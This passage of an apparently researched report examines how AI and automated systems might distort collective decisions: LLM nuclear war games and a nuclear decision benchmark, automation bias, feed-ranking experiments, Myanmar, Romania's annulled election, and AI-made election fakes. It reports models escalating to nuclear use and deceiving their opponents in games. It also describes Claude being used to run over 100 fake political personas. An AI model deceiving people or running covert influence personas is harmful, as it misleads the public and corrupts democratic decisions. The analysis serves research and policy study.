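A side won outright if it gained a large enough lead in territory. Otherwise, the side that was ahead when time ran out won.

In 95% of the games, at least one side reached "limited nuclear use" or a more severe level. The table shows the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached each level.

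| Model | Limited nuclear use or higher | Threat to destroy cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The figures for nuclear use may be slightly too high, because two of the steps above limited use are threats rather than strikes. The figures for all-out war include both deliberate and accidental escalation. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it in two, but only because accidents escalated its choices, from a final warning in one game and from a series of tactical strikes in the other.

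No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats and strikes rarely made an opponent back down. The other side de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

GPT-5.2 changed the most between scenarios. It was cautious without a deadline and lost all four of its games against other models, but with a deadline it won six of eight, and its median peak escalation per game rose from moving tactical weapons forward to threatening cities. A model that seems safe in one test may therefore be dangerous in another. But the scenarios with deadlines also described different and often more frightening crises, and Payne acknowledges he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the crisis.

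*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. The scenarios were repeated with different countries in the leading role, and every model answered every version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons.

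Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common. Threats and use together made up 8% to 23% of a model's answers, with Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 the lowest and the Chinese model GLM-4.7 the highest.

The gap between under 2% and 95% is smaller than it looks, because one figure counts answers and the other counts games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players together made about 31 choices. If each choice had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, independently of the others, the share of games that included it would be

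1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

A chance of about 9% per choice would be enough to reach 95%. Payne's models were still more violent than those in the benchmark, but the difference is much smaller than it appears from the headline figures. Similarly, if people consult any real adviser throughout a long crisis, a small chance of terrible advice on each occasion becomes a large chance of receiving it at least once.

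The answers were also inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asked only once would have no way of knowing that the answer might change. The answers also varied by country, with nuclear options making up 31% of answers across all models when North Korea was making the decision and 10% when the United States was. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, since real nuclear doctrines differ and a threat that makes sense for one state may not for another.

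### From the game to the world

The instructions probably caused some of the violence in Payne's games. In his first-strike scenario, the models were told that the enemy might launch within hours, that hesitation meant annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Two of the three all-out wars occurred in that scenario. In the third, each leader was told to consider all options because defeat meant the destruction of the regime. A real adviser could receive equally alarming reports, but a government would also have people whose job was to question them.

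The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that escalated further gained territory, and threats against cities counted for much less unless somebody had already used a nuclear weapon. Games with a deadline ended there, and the side with more territory won, so a strike on the last turn had no aftermath. Under those rules, an attack that would be insane in real life could be a sensible move. Payne didn't have people play the same game, and they might have behaved much like the models.

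But the rules didn't force the models to escalate. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a scenario about keeping allies, neither side went beyond announcing in 40 turns that it was considering using nuclear weapons. Models with the same instructions also behaved very differently, so some of the behavior Payne observed must come from the models themselves.

The benchmark is less dramatic but also less like a real decision, because its options didn't include consulting allies, sending a private message or asking for better information. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, the models chose it 19% of the time, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

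These simulations contain hardly any institutions, which is a bigger problem for the claim about fragile institutions. A single model stands in for the president, the cabinet, the generals and the intelligence services. Nobody resigns, leaks the plan to a newspaper or refuses an order. The games therefore provide some evidence on how two leaders can drive each other towards disaster, but very little on how one bad recommendation would spread through a government or who would stop it.

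The simulations also put no lives at risk, although Rivera and colleagues told their models that the actions would have real consequences. Payne suggests that fear may have helped keep human leaders from using nuclear weapons since 1945, and that models may lack it. He also points out that the record since 1945 is short and contains only crises that ended without nuclear use, so people may be less reliable than they seem.

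### Whether people follow the machine

Bad advice causes harm only if someone acts on it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own evidence points the other way, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine that deserves trust. Military accidents have involved both. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. The automated systems of Patriot missile batteries made identification errors, and operators followed established practice by relying on the automated settings. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's computer system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

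Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a suggestion, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the suggestion would be right, so it was no more reliable than a coin toss. They also described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in training.

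People who knew almost nothing about AI switched their answer after about 20% of the AI's suggestions. The rate was 25% among people with a little more knowledge and experience, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. These figures include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they measure the advice's influence rather than the harm it did.

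Members of the public won't advise a president during a missile alert, so Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%, after adjustment for age, sex, skill at the task, and knowledge of and trust in AI. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been thoroughly tested, which made little difference to the comparison group.

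In both groups, the researchers classified about 45% of responses as rejections of correct advice. This probably overstates how much people distrusted the AI, because the totals are close to what one would expect if the researchers had counted every easy round with AI advice, including rounds where the advice matched the person's first answer and there was nothing to reject.

The cadets' results are fairly encouraging about catching mistakes. If a wrong recommendation needed approval from three officers who judged independently, all three would accept it about 6 times in 10,000 at the cadets' rate of 8.3%, and about 6 times in 1,000 at the public's rate of 18.2%. As with the three officers and the single warning program, much of that protection disappears if they rely on the same screen or follow one another.

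People in a real command post would probably trust the system more than the participants in this experiment did. Kahn and colleagues cite a review finding that people make more errors of this kind when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A warning program that has been right for ten years is therefore especially hard to doubt when it makes a mistake. Commanders could also order their staff to follow the program, and then the staff's own judgement would hardly matter.

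The cadets were students whose only reward for taking part was a bonus worth 0.1% of their course marks. There is less evidence on serving officers. Kahn and colleagues mention surveys of military samples by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, in which respondents trusted AI in theory but were cautious about how it should be used and overseen. Survey answers are weak evidence of how officers would act with four minutes left to decide.

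The aircraft task fits the claim about narrow AI better than the war games do, because a program that recognises aircraft needs no other ability. It is also evidence that such a system can influence a decision without being persuasive, since the participants saw only a one-line verdict.

### Who keeps control of the weapons

Jensen and colleagues list seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Israel and North Korea are not on the list. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. American legislators Ted Lieu and Edward Markey had sought a stronger guarantee in 2023, when they introduced a bill that would have required human oversight by law.

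If governments keep these commitments, a machine is much less likely to launch missiles by itself, but the commitments do much less to prevent bad advice. A president who orders an attack after reading a false summary written by an AI has still made the decision personally. The American nuclear policy review of 2022 went further than most statements by promising to keep a human involved in actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. But the human who passes on the summary may have no other source to check it against.

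Governments have addressed this problem more directly for military AI in general. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which calls on them to train the people who use or approve these systems to understand the systems' limits, partly to reduce automation bias. The cadets' results are consistent with such training being effective, but Kahn and colleagues didn't test the training, and people who choose a military academy may differ from other students in many ways.

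Armed forces already rely on AI advice in conventional war. In the 2026 war against Iran, American commanders reportedly used the Maven Smart System, which helps to identify targets, to get in minutes information that once took hours or days. The system is designed to save time, but its speed can also leave less time for anyone to object. If armed forces used similar systems to interpret warnings of a nuclear attack, a leader could remain formally in control and still receive a mistaken assessment before anyone had checked it.

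None of these experiments tested an adviser trying to manipulate its own leader. Payne's models often deceived their opponents, and in the middle range of escalation Claude did more than it had announced 70% of the time, but the game allowed deception and the opponents were other models. Persuasion studies show that chatbots can change the minds of ordinary volunteers. No one yet knows whether a chatbot could do the same to a suspicious head of government surrounded by rival advisers.

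## What deployed feeds and influence campaigns have done

For more than a decade, ranking programs have chosen what billions of people see first when they open a social media app. Researchers have tested how feeds influence individuals by altering the feeds of real users and then surveying them. The evidence on how such influence spreads to collective decisions, and on whether anyone corrects it, comes from historical cases and is much messier. These cases include the expulsion of the Rohingya from Myanmar, the annulment of a presidential election in Romania, and several elections in which campaigns used AI to make propaganda.

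### How a feed chooses

A feed that ranks posts by predicted engagement works roughly like this:

1. When someone opens the app, the system gathers a thousand or more recent posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from strangers.
2. A model uses past behaviour to estimate how likely the person is to like each post, repost it, reply to it and so on.
3. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.
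4. It shows the posts with the highest scores first and records how the person reacts, which helps to train the next version of the model.

Twitter, now called X, published much of its ranking code in 2023. Cut down to four of its terms, the formula was

score = 0.5 × P(like) + 1 × P(repost) + 13.5 × P(reply) − 74 × P(hide or mute)

If a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's wedding photo, a 1% chance of reposting it and a 0.5% chance of replying, the photo scores about 0.13. An insulting post about a politician with a 4% chance of a like, 2% of a repost and 3% of a reply scores about 0.45, so it appears first. An angry reply counts as much as a friendly one. If the user also had a 0.5% chance of hiding the insult, its score would drop to about 0.08 and the photo would appear first. The full formula gives even larger weights to two other predictions, +75 for a reply that the post's author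 engages with and −369 for a report to the platform, but it has no term for whether a post is true.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared the posts Twitter's ranking picked for users with those they would have seen in a chronological feed. The ranked posts expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and made readers feel worse about their political opponents. Users rated the ranked posts slightly higher overall, but they rated the political ones lower than those in the chronological feed. The ranking apparently selected political posts for the reactions they drew, even though users would have preferred others.

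### Changing Facebook during an election

None of this shows that feeds change anyone's politics. During the 2020 American election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on large experiments to test whether feeds have this effect. The academics had the final say on the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from ranked feeds to feeds that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, these users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. They also spent about a fifth less time on the platforms. According to *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, from UT Austin's Moody College of Communication,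 people with ranked feeds spent 73% more time per day on the platforms than the average American user, while people with chronological feeds spent 37% more. Switching feeds had no significant effect on users' political knowledge, their positions on issues or their hostility towards supporters of the other party (affective polarisation).

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the popular theory that people become extreme because they hear only from their own side. Half of the 23,377 users in the experiment kept their ordinary feed, while the rest got one that ranked posts lower if they came from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. The change reduced these sources from 54% of what people saw to 36%. None of the eight main measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the experiment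 was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

Other parts of the project produced similar results. Removing most reshared posts for three months made people less informed about the news but no less polarised, according to CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* found that removing political adverts for six weeks had no detectable effect on turnout or opinions of the candidates.

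### Two experiments on X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) did find a political effect. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 active American users to spend about seven weeks on either X's ranked feed or its chronological one, assigned at random. About three-quarters of the participants had already been using the ranked feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the ranking off and, unlike in the Meta studies, of switching it on.

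Switching the ranking on moved people's opinions to the right. Compared with users who stayed on the chronological feed, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president. The margins of error are wide, and the true effect on the Trump question could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 10 points. Switching the ranking off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions.

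Posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and posts from political activists appeared 27% more often. Conservative posts were 20% more likely to appear in the ranked feed, and liberal posts 3% more likely. People who switched the ranking on began to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds as well. People who switched it off kept following the same accounts, which may be why their opinions didn't move back.

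In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the feed more selectively. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's X feed, and a language model picked out posts that expressed things like hatred of the other party or support for political violence. For a week in the summer of 2024, the extension moved these posts down for some of the 1,256 participants and added more of them for others, while control groups saw their usual feeds.

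People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate these shifts with about three years of change in American public feeling. That comparison overstates the result, because the national trend has lasted for decades and nobody knows whether the experimental shift lasted a month. The statistical evidence is also fairly weak, with an uncertainty range of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warmer group. Still, reducing and increasing hostile posts had opposite effects, and most participants hadn't noticed any change in their feeds.

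### Why the results differ

The Facebook experiment on like-minded sources could have detected an effect as large as the one on X, so small samples don't explain the disagreement. Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different outcomes. Neither Guess and colleagues nor Gauthier and colleagues found any effect on affective polarisation. The effect on X was on opinions about current events, which are presumably easier to change.

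The direction of the switch also matters. If a feed influences people by leading them to new accounts, switching it off years later is a poor test of its effect. Most of the evidence that feeds are harmless comes from switching them off. However, the people on X who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than the rest and used X more for news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences but couldn't exclude others, such as a stronger wish for control.

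The platforms also differed in how much political material they carried. Political posts made up about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020, compared with roughly half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X, so even a drastic change to the political posts would leave most of a Facebook feed unchanged. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook manager who leaked internal documents, told the *Washington Post*, in an article republished by Stars and Stripes (2023), that the timing was also a problem, because by the autumn of 2020 Meta had already introduced some of its most aggressive election protections and thousands of users had already joined huge groups that would fill a chronological feed with dubious posts.

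A chronological feed also changes many things at once. On Facebook it reduced incivility but increased untrustworthy content, and these two changes might push people's attitudes in opposite directions. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the amount of hostility, which probably explains why they found an effect on affective polarisation when the other studies didn't.

### Weeks and years

These experiments lasted between one week and three months, whereas many users have had a ranked feed for ten years. Suppose each seven-week period adds an effect of size e, and a share k of the effect that already exists survives into the next period. In the long run the total effect approaches

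total = e / (1 − k)

Gauthier and colleagues found an overall effect on political attitudes of 0.12 standard deviations, which can serve as e. The total stays at 0.12 if nothing survives from one period to the next, reaches 0.24 if half survives, and reaches 1.2 if 90% survives, which would transform a country's politics. The last figure is hard to believe, since people would probably stop responding long before the total got that high. But the experiment doesn't measure k, the share that survives, so its result is compatible with either a small or an enormous total effect. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, notes that party loyalty may take much longer to shift than such an experiment can last.

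Running experiments on individuals for longer wouldn't detect harm that reaches everyone. When researchers change one person's feed, that person's friends, newspapers and politicians are still influenced by the old ranking. If politicians have learned to write angrier posts because ranking rewards them, both the treatment group and the control group hear angrier politicians, so comparing the groups doesn't reveal the effect. To detect it, researchers would have to compare whole countries or regions, which differ in many other ways.

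*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024) covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, some of whom deactivated their accounts before the vote. Gauthier and colleagues report that leaving Facebook reduced support for Trump, though not by enough to meet the study's own standard of significance, and that an earlier deactivation experiment in 2018 had reduced polarisation. But deactivation removes friends, groups and adverts as well as the ranking algorithm, so one can't tell how much of the effect was due to the algorithm.

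### Myanmar

The worst harm seriously attributed to a social media platform took place in Myanmar in 2016 and 2017. The victims were the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority from Rakhine State in the west of the country. A 1982 law had left most of them without citizenship. Army operations had already driven some 200,000 of them into Bangladesh in 1978 and about 250,000 in 1991 and 1992. In 2012, when very few people in Myanmar had internet access, violence between Buddhists and Muslims in Rakhine killed around 200 people and forced about 140,000 from their homes.

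Facebook use in Myanmar grew quickly after that. The price of a SIM card fell from hundreds of dollars to about $1.50 in 2014, and by 2018 some 20 million of the country's just over 50 million people used Facebook. For many of them, it was the only part of the internet they used. Nationalist monks, politicians and soldiers used it to portray the Rohingya as invaders and vermin. Reuters reported in 2018 that only two people who spoke Burmese were reviewing content for Facebook in early 2015.

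In October 2016 and August 2017, Rohingya militants attacked police posts. The army responded by killing and raping civilians and burning hundreds of villages. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh after August 2017. A United Nations fact-finding mission considered 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate and called for the army's top commanders to be prosecuted for genocide.

The mission's 2018 report described Facebook as a useful instrument for people who wanted to spread hatred, and called the company's response "slow and ineffective". It called for an independent investigation into how far posts had led to discrimination and violence, but did not say that Facebook caused the killings. The mission's chairman, Marzuki Darusman, had gone further that March, in a better-known but less considered remark to reporters that social media had played a "determining role".

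Amnesty International went further in 2022, concluding that Meta's algorithms had actively promoted hatred of the Rohingya, that the company had substantially contributed to the abuses they suffered, and that it owed them compensation. Amnesty relied partly on the documents that Haugen had leaked. One of these, from 2020, discussed a video of Wirathu, a monk known for his sermons against Muslims. More than 70% of the video's views came from people who were shown it as a suggestion after another video, rather than from people who had looked for it. That is good evidence of what the recommendation system could do, but it dates from three years after the massacres.

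Myanmar's army ran much of the campaign itself. *The New York Times* reported in October 2018 that as many as 700 soldiers and officers had run a secret operation on Facebook, using fake accounts and pages about pop stars and other harmless subjects to gather an audience. Facebook had removed the accounts of several commanders in August, including that of the army's chief, Min Aung Hlaing. In November, after a review it had commissioned, Facebook admitted that it hadn't done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence.

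Facebook is unlikely to have caused the decision to attack the Rohingya. The generals had expelled Rohingya twice before without social media, and the soldiers who burned the villages were following orders and did not need to be persuaded by a feed. But the 2017 campaign was far larger than the earlier ones, and most of the Burmese public supported it or looked away. Years of hateful posts may have contributed to that. Civilians also joined in some of the killing, and it is easier to imagine a post influencing them than a general. Among the four steps, Facebook's most likely contribution was to the failure of correction, because it left fewer people willing to object.

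It's also hard to separate the effects of ranking from those of the rest of the platform. In September 2017, chain messages on Facebook Messenger warned Buddhists and Muslims that the other group would attack on the eleventh. The day passed without the predicted violence. Messenger delivers what people send, so the rumours spread without ranking. A network that showed posts only in chronological order would still have given the army an audience of millions.

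Better causal evidence is possible in principle. The economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that when hostile posts about refugees became more common in Germany, attacks on refugees rose more in towns where more people used Facebook, and that local internet outages weakened this connection. A similar study of Rakhine would need detailed records of who saw what, which only Meta could supply, and reliable dates and places for attacks that the army tried to hide. Without such a study, it is reasonable to believe that Facebook made the violence worse, but nobody can reliably estimate by how much.

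Myanmar shows that a narrow system can be involved in mass atrocity when a state is already prepared to commit one. The death toll was about a thousandth of the threshold for a global catastrophe. The case combined two of the routes to harm. The army deliberately misused the platform, and the platform's ranking system, as far as anyone knows, promoted hatred only because people reacted to it.

### The argument that demand sets the limit

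Myanmar's army had an audience that was largely willing to believe it. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made this kind of demand central to their reply to fears about AI propaganda, *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023). Others had warned that generative AI, which produces text, images and sound, would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and more personal. Simon and colleagues answered each point:

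- The internet already contains far more falsehood than anyone can read. What limits its influence is the number of people who want it and the attention they have to spare, so producing more of it changes little.
- People who want to fool others could already edit photographs well, and they mostly don't bother, because crude fakes work on those who are inclined to believe them. Reliable news organisations can use AI to improve their work too.
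- Personalised messages have only small advantages over general ones, and a propagandist still has to get them in front of the right person.

Facebook data from 2020 support their claim about attention. People in the control group of a study by Nyhan and colleagues saw about 267 items a day, of which 0.76%, or about two, came from sources that had repeatedly posted misinformation. The study also found evidence of demand for like-minded content. When the researchers reduced the number of posts from like-minded sources, people reacted to a larger share of the ones that remained.

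But platforms can change both demand and attention. X's ranking shifted attention from newspapers to activists, and people who hadn't asked for those activists then chose to follow them. Simon and colleagues' argument applies well to a propagandist who can only produce more material, but less well to someone who controls the ranking or learns how to exploit it.

### AI fakes in the elections of 2024

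More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024, and many people expected a large number of deepfakes, realistic AI-made videos or recordings of things that never happened. Some appeared, including a January phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told thousands of New Hampshire voters not to vote in the state's primary. Biden won the primary easily, and the consultant behind the calls was fined $6 million.

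On the whole, the fakes were few and had little visible effect. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found 16 pieces of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes that went viral during the British general election, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. Meta said that AI-made content accounted for less than 1% of the election-related misinformation its fact-checkers identified. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, examined 78 uses of AI in elections and found that about half weren't meant to deceive anyone. They thought that someone could usually have made equally misleading versions of the deceptive ones without AI. All these counts leave out fakes that nobody recognised.

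Matishak (2026), in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*, reports from unnamed sources that a classified assessment by American intelligence agencies found no successful foreign interference in the presidential race, although Russia, China and Iran had all run influence campaigns. The assessment looked at foreign governments rather than at AI. American officials usually reserve "interference" for attacks on the voting process and use "influence" for propaganda, so the finding doesn't show that the propaganda changed nobody's mind.

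### Romania's annulled vote

Romania's 2024 presidential election comes closest to being a case in which a feed changed a collective decision. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls put below 10%, won the first round on 24 November with 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending, but his videos had spread widely on TikTok, whose feed consists mostly of clips that its ranking program selects from accounts the viewer doesn't follow.

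Intelligence documents that the president declassified on 4 December described a coordinated campaign. About 25,000 TikTok accounts had become highly active in the two weeks before the vote, and one supporter had paid influencers about $381,000. The documents suggested that a state was behind it and pointed to Russian methods, but they didn't prove that Russia was responsible. The Romanian outlet Snoop later reported that the National Liberals, a governing party, had paid for one of the influencer campaigns that ended up helping Georgescu.

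The attempts at correction went badly. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount, then confirmed the result on 2 December because the votes were genuine and correctly counted. Four days later it annulled the whole election, two days before the final round, in which Romanians abroad had already begun to vote. A recount can catch counting errors but can't identify the votes that a manipulated feed produced, so the judges had to choose between accepting a suspect result and cancelling millions of real votes. The electoral authorities then barred Georgescu from the new election.

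Nobody has established how many votes the campaign moved. The rerun in May 2025 suggests that much of the far-right support already existed. In the first round of 2024, Georgescu and another far-right candidate, George Simion, together won about 37%. In the first round of 2025, without Georgescu on the ballot, Simion won 41%, though he lost the runoff to Nicușor Dan. So the TikTok campaign probably didn't create Romania's far-right vote, but it may well have helped to decide which candidate received it. In a crowded first round, that can be enough to put a candidate in the runoff. Only the top two advance, and in November 2024 fewer than 3,000 votes separated second place from third.

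The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, argued in Munich in February 2025 that if a few hundred thousand dollars of foreign advertising could destroy a democracy, it hadn't been strong in the first place. This is close to the claim that collective decision-making is fragile, though he meant it as a criticism of the Romanian court that annulled the presidential election. The episode caused a national crisis, with protests and lasting distrust but no collapse. The main AI involved was TikTok's ranking program, which people exploited. Deepfakes and chatbots played little part.

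### What AI companies have caught

The companies that make chatbots publish reports on propagandists they have banned. OpenAI's first, in May 2024, described five covert operations from Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company. None had gained a large real audience by using OpenAI's models. A report from Anthropic in April 2025 described an operation closer to the swarms that worry some researchers. A commercial firm had used Claude to run more than 100 fake political personas on Facebook and X for several clients. Claude wrote the comments and decided when each persona should like, share or ignore a post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but nothing they posted went viral.

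More recent campaigns have had similar trouble. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* describes an OpenAI report of October 2026 on an Iran-linked operation that had published about 100 articles under invented names since July 2025. The monitoring firm Graphika found that three groups of China-linked accounts drew most of their attention on X from one another. The Russian operation Doppelgänger used more than 50 fake accounts, over 1,000 bots and more than 150,000 posts to target American, Israeli and French voters at once.

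This evidence fits the view that attention is scarce. But companies can report only what they detect, and a careful operator could run an open model on private computers where no company would see it. AI companies also have an interest in reporting that people who misused their products failed. The operation Anthropic reported seems to have aimed at lasting relationships with real users rather than viral posts, so counting viral posts is a poor way to judge whether it worked.

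### The American midterms of 2026

The congressional elections of 3 November 2026 were a much larger trial. Spending on AI-made political adverts was about $50,000 in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) counted at least $19.7 million by late May, about 1% of what congressional and gubernatorial campaigns had spent on advertising. The project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) put the figure at just under $80 million in early September. By the last weekend before the elections, it had passed $187 million, for close to 300 adverts. These are minimum figures, because the researchers found the adverts through news reports, disclaimers and their own monitoring.

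Over 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. One advert showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". Another showed James Talarico, a Democrat in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon. Both men won. According to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), strategists thought many of the adverts were too absurd to persuade anyone. A programmer in Dallas remembered noticing that the adverts were fake but couldn't recall any of their messages.

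The headline of the KPBS article overstates what an election result can show. Democrats won by a wide margin, as many polls had predicted, and no one knows how they would have done without the adverts. If the adverts had moved every race by half a point, no one could have seen it in a landslide, so the Republicans' losses don't show that the adverts failed. Ken Paxton's victory in the Texas primary, which followed an advert that showed his rival dancing with a Democrat, is equally weak evidence that they worked. We can reasonably conclude that a more than three-thousandfold increase in spending had no noticeable effect.

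Foreign campaigns keep failing to win attention, but advertisers buy it, so lack of reach can't explain why the adverts did so little. Voters saw them and were apparently unmoved, which suggests that credibility and existing loyalties limited their effect. That supports Simon and colleagues, although the result may depend on the quality of today's fakes. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, expects that nobody will be able to tell fake from real by 2028.

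Foreign governments tried as well. *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms* (Matishak, 2026) reports that a classified assessment described Russian efforts to harm the Democrats and destroy confidence in the vote, along with Chinese, Iranian and North Korean activity. The US government had also weakened its own defences. Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026) quotes CNN's finding that the channels for warning local election officials were at their weakest since 2016. The vote still passed without major disruption, which is mildly reassuring about American elections. But because the result was lopsided, the vote hardly tested whether anyone could correct a false story.

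Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that the bigger threat is a slow loss of trust in institutions, which election results can't measure. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, they can dismiss genuine recordings as fake. About 61% of Americans said they were concerned that deepfakes had affected the midterms. Republicans were more concerned than Democrats, even though their own side had made most of the adverts. Concern about deepfakes isn't the same as distrust of institutions, and some of it is sensible.

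The argument about demand is weakest where people look for answers themselves. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (The Standard, 2026) describes a survey of American voters in which one in five planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and twice as many had already received election details from an AI search summary. Only 1% called AI their most credible source. Groups on the left and the right have begun to study how chatbots describe their candidates and how to improve those descriptions. A propagandist who managed to slant AI answers wouldn't need to compete for voters' attention, because the voters would already be asking the questions.

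## Cases of false signals, market crashes, bank runs and nuclear alarms

Sudden crises are the best evidence on how a disturbance spreads to a collective decision and what corrects it. A market crash can be over within an hour, and the exchange's computers record every trade, whereas propaganda works over weeks or years and nobody can say exactly how many votes it changed. The cases below mostly involved simple automation or none, and the worst of them was a national crisis.

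### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On that afternoon American share prices fell 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the American regulators for futures and shares investigated, and published the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). An edited summary appears in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The trouble began with the E-mini, a contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. In New York time, the crash went like this:

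1. By 2:30 p.m. worries about European debt had pushed the Dow Jones index down about 2.5%. Standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.
2. At 2:32 a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price and however fast that turned out to be.
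3. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the first contracts. They rarely hold much for long, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of the 3,300 they had accumulated. The heavy trading led the fund's program to sell faster, and the price fell 3% in four minutes.
4. From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 the high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, many of them with each other, and ended up with only about 200 more than before. The price fell another 1.7%.
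5. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computer stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

The fund's program treated heavy trading as a sign of plenty of buyers, but trading can also be heavy because nobody wants to keep what they have just bought. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands *k* times over the next minute. Those trades alone would make it sell 0.09*k* contracts in the minute after. If *k* is 5, the effect dies away. If *k* is above 11, the program's own sales are enough to make it sell more and more. The crash didn't require *k* to be that high, because other frightened sellers were also adding to the volume. The same fund had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that took price and time into account.

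The halt worked because it gave buyers time to come back. It did not remove the trigger, since the program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising.

There was a separate crisis in shares. The firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell them had programs that paused automatically when prices moved too far, leaving staff to decide whether to restart. Prices had fallen across so many securities at once that some staff feared a disaster they hadn't heard about yet, and many firms withdrew from the market. The only offers left to buy some shares were placeholders, so some sold for as little as one cent, while a few buyers paid $100,000 for a share. By about 3:00 most prices were back to normal. That evening the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60% above or below the 2:40 price. The main indices closed about 3% down.

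The pause in Chicago helped because the exchange stopped buyers and sellers together, but pausing did damage in the share market because the trading firms stopped buying while everyone else kept selling.

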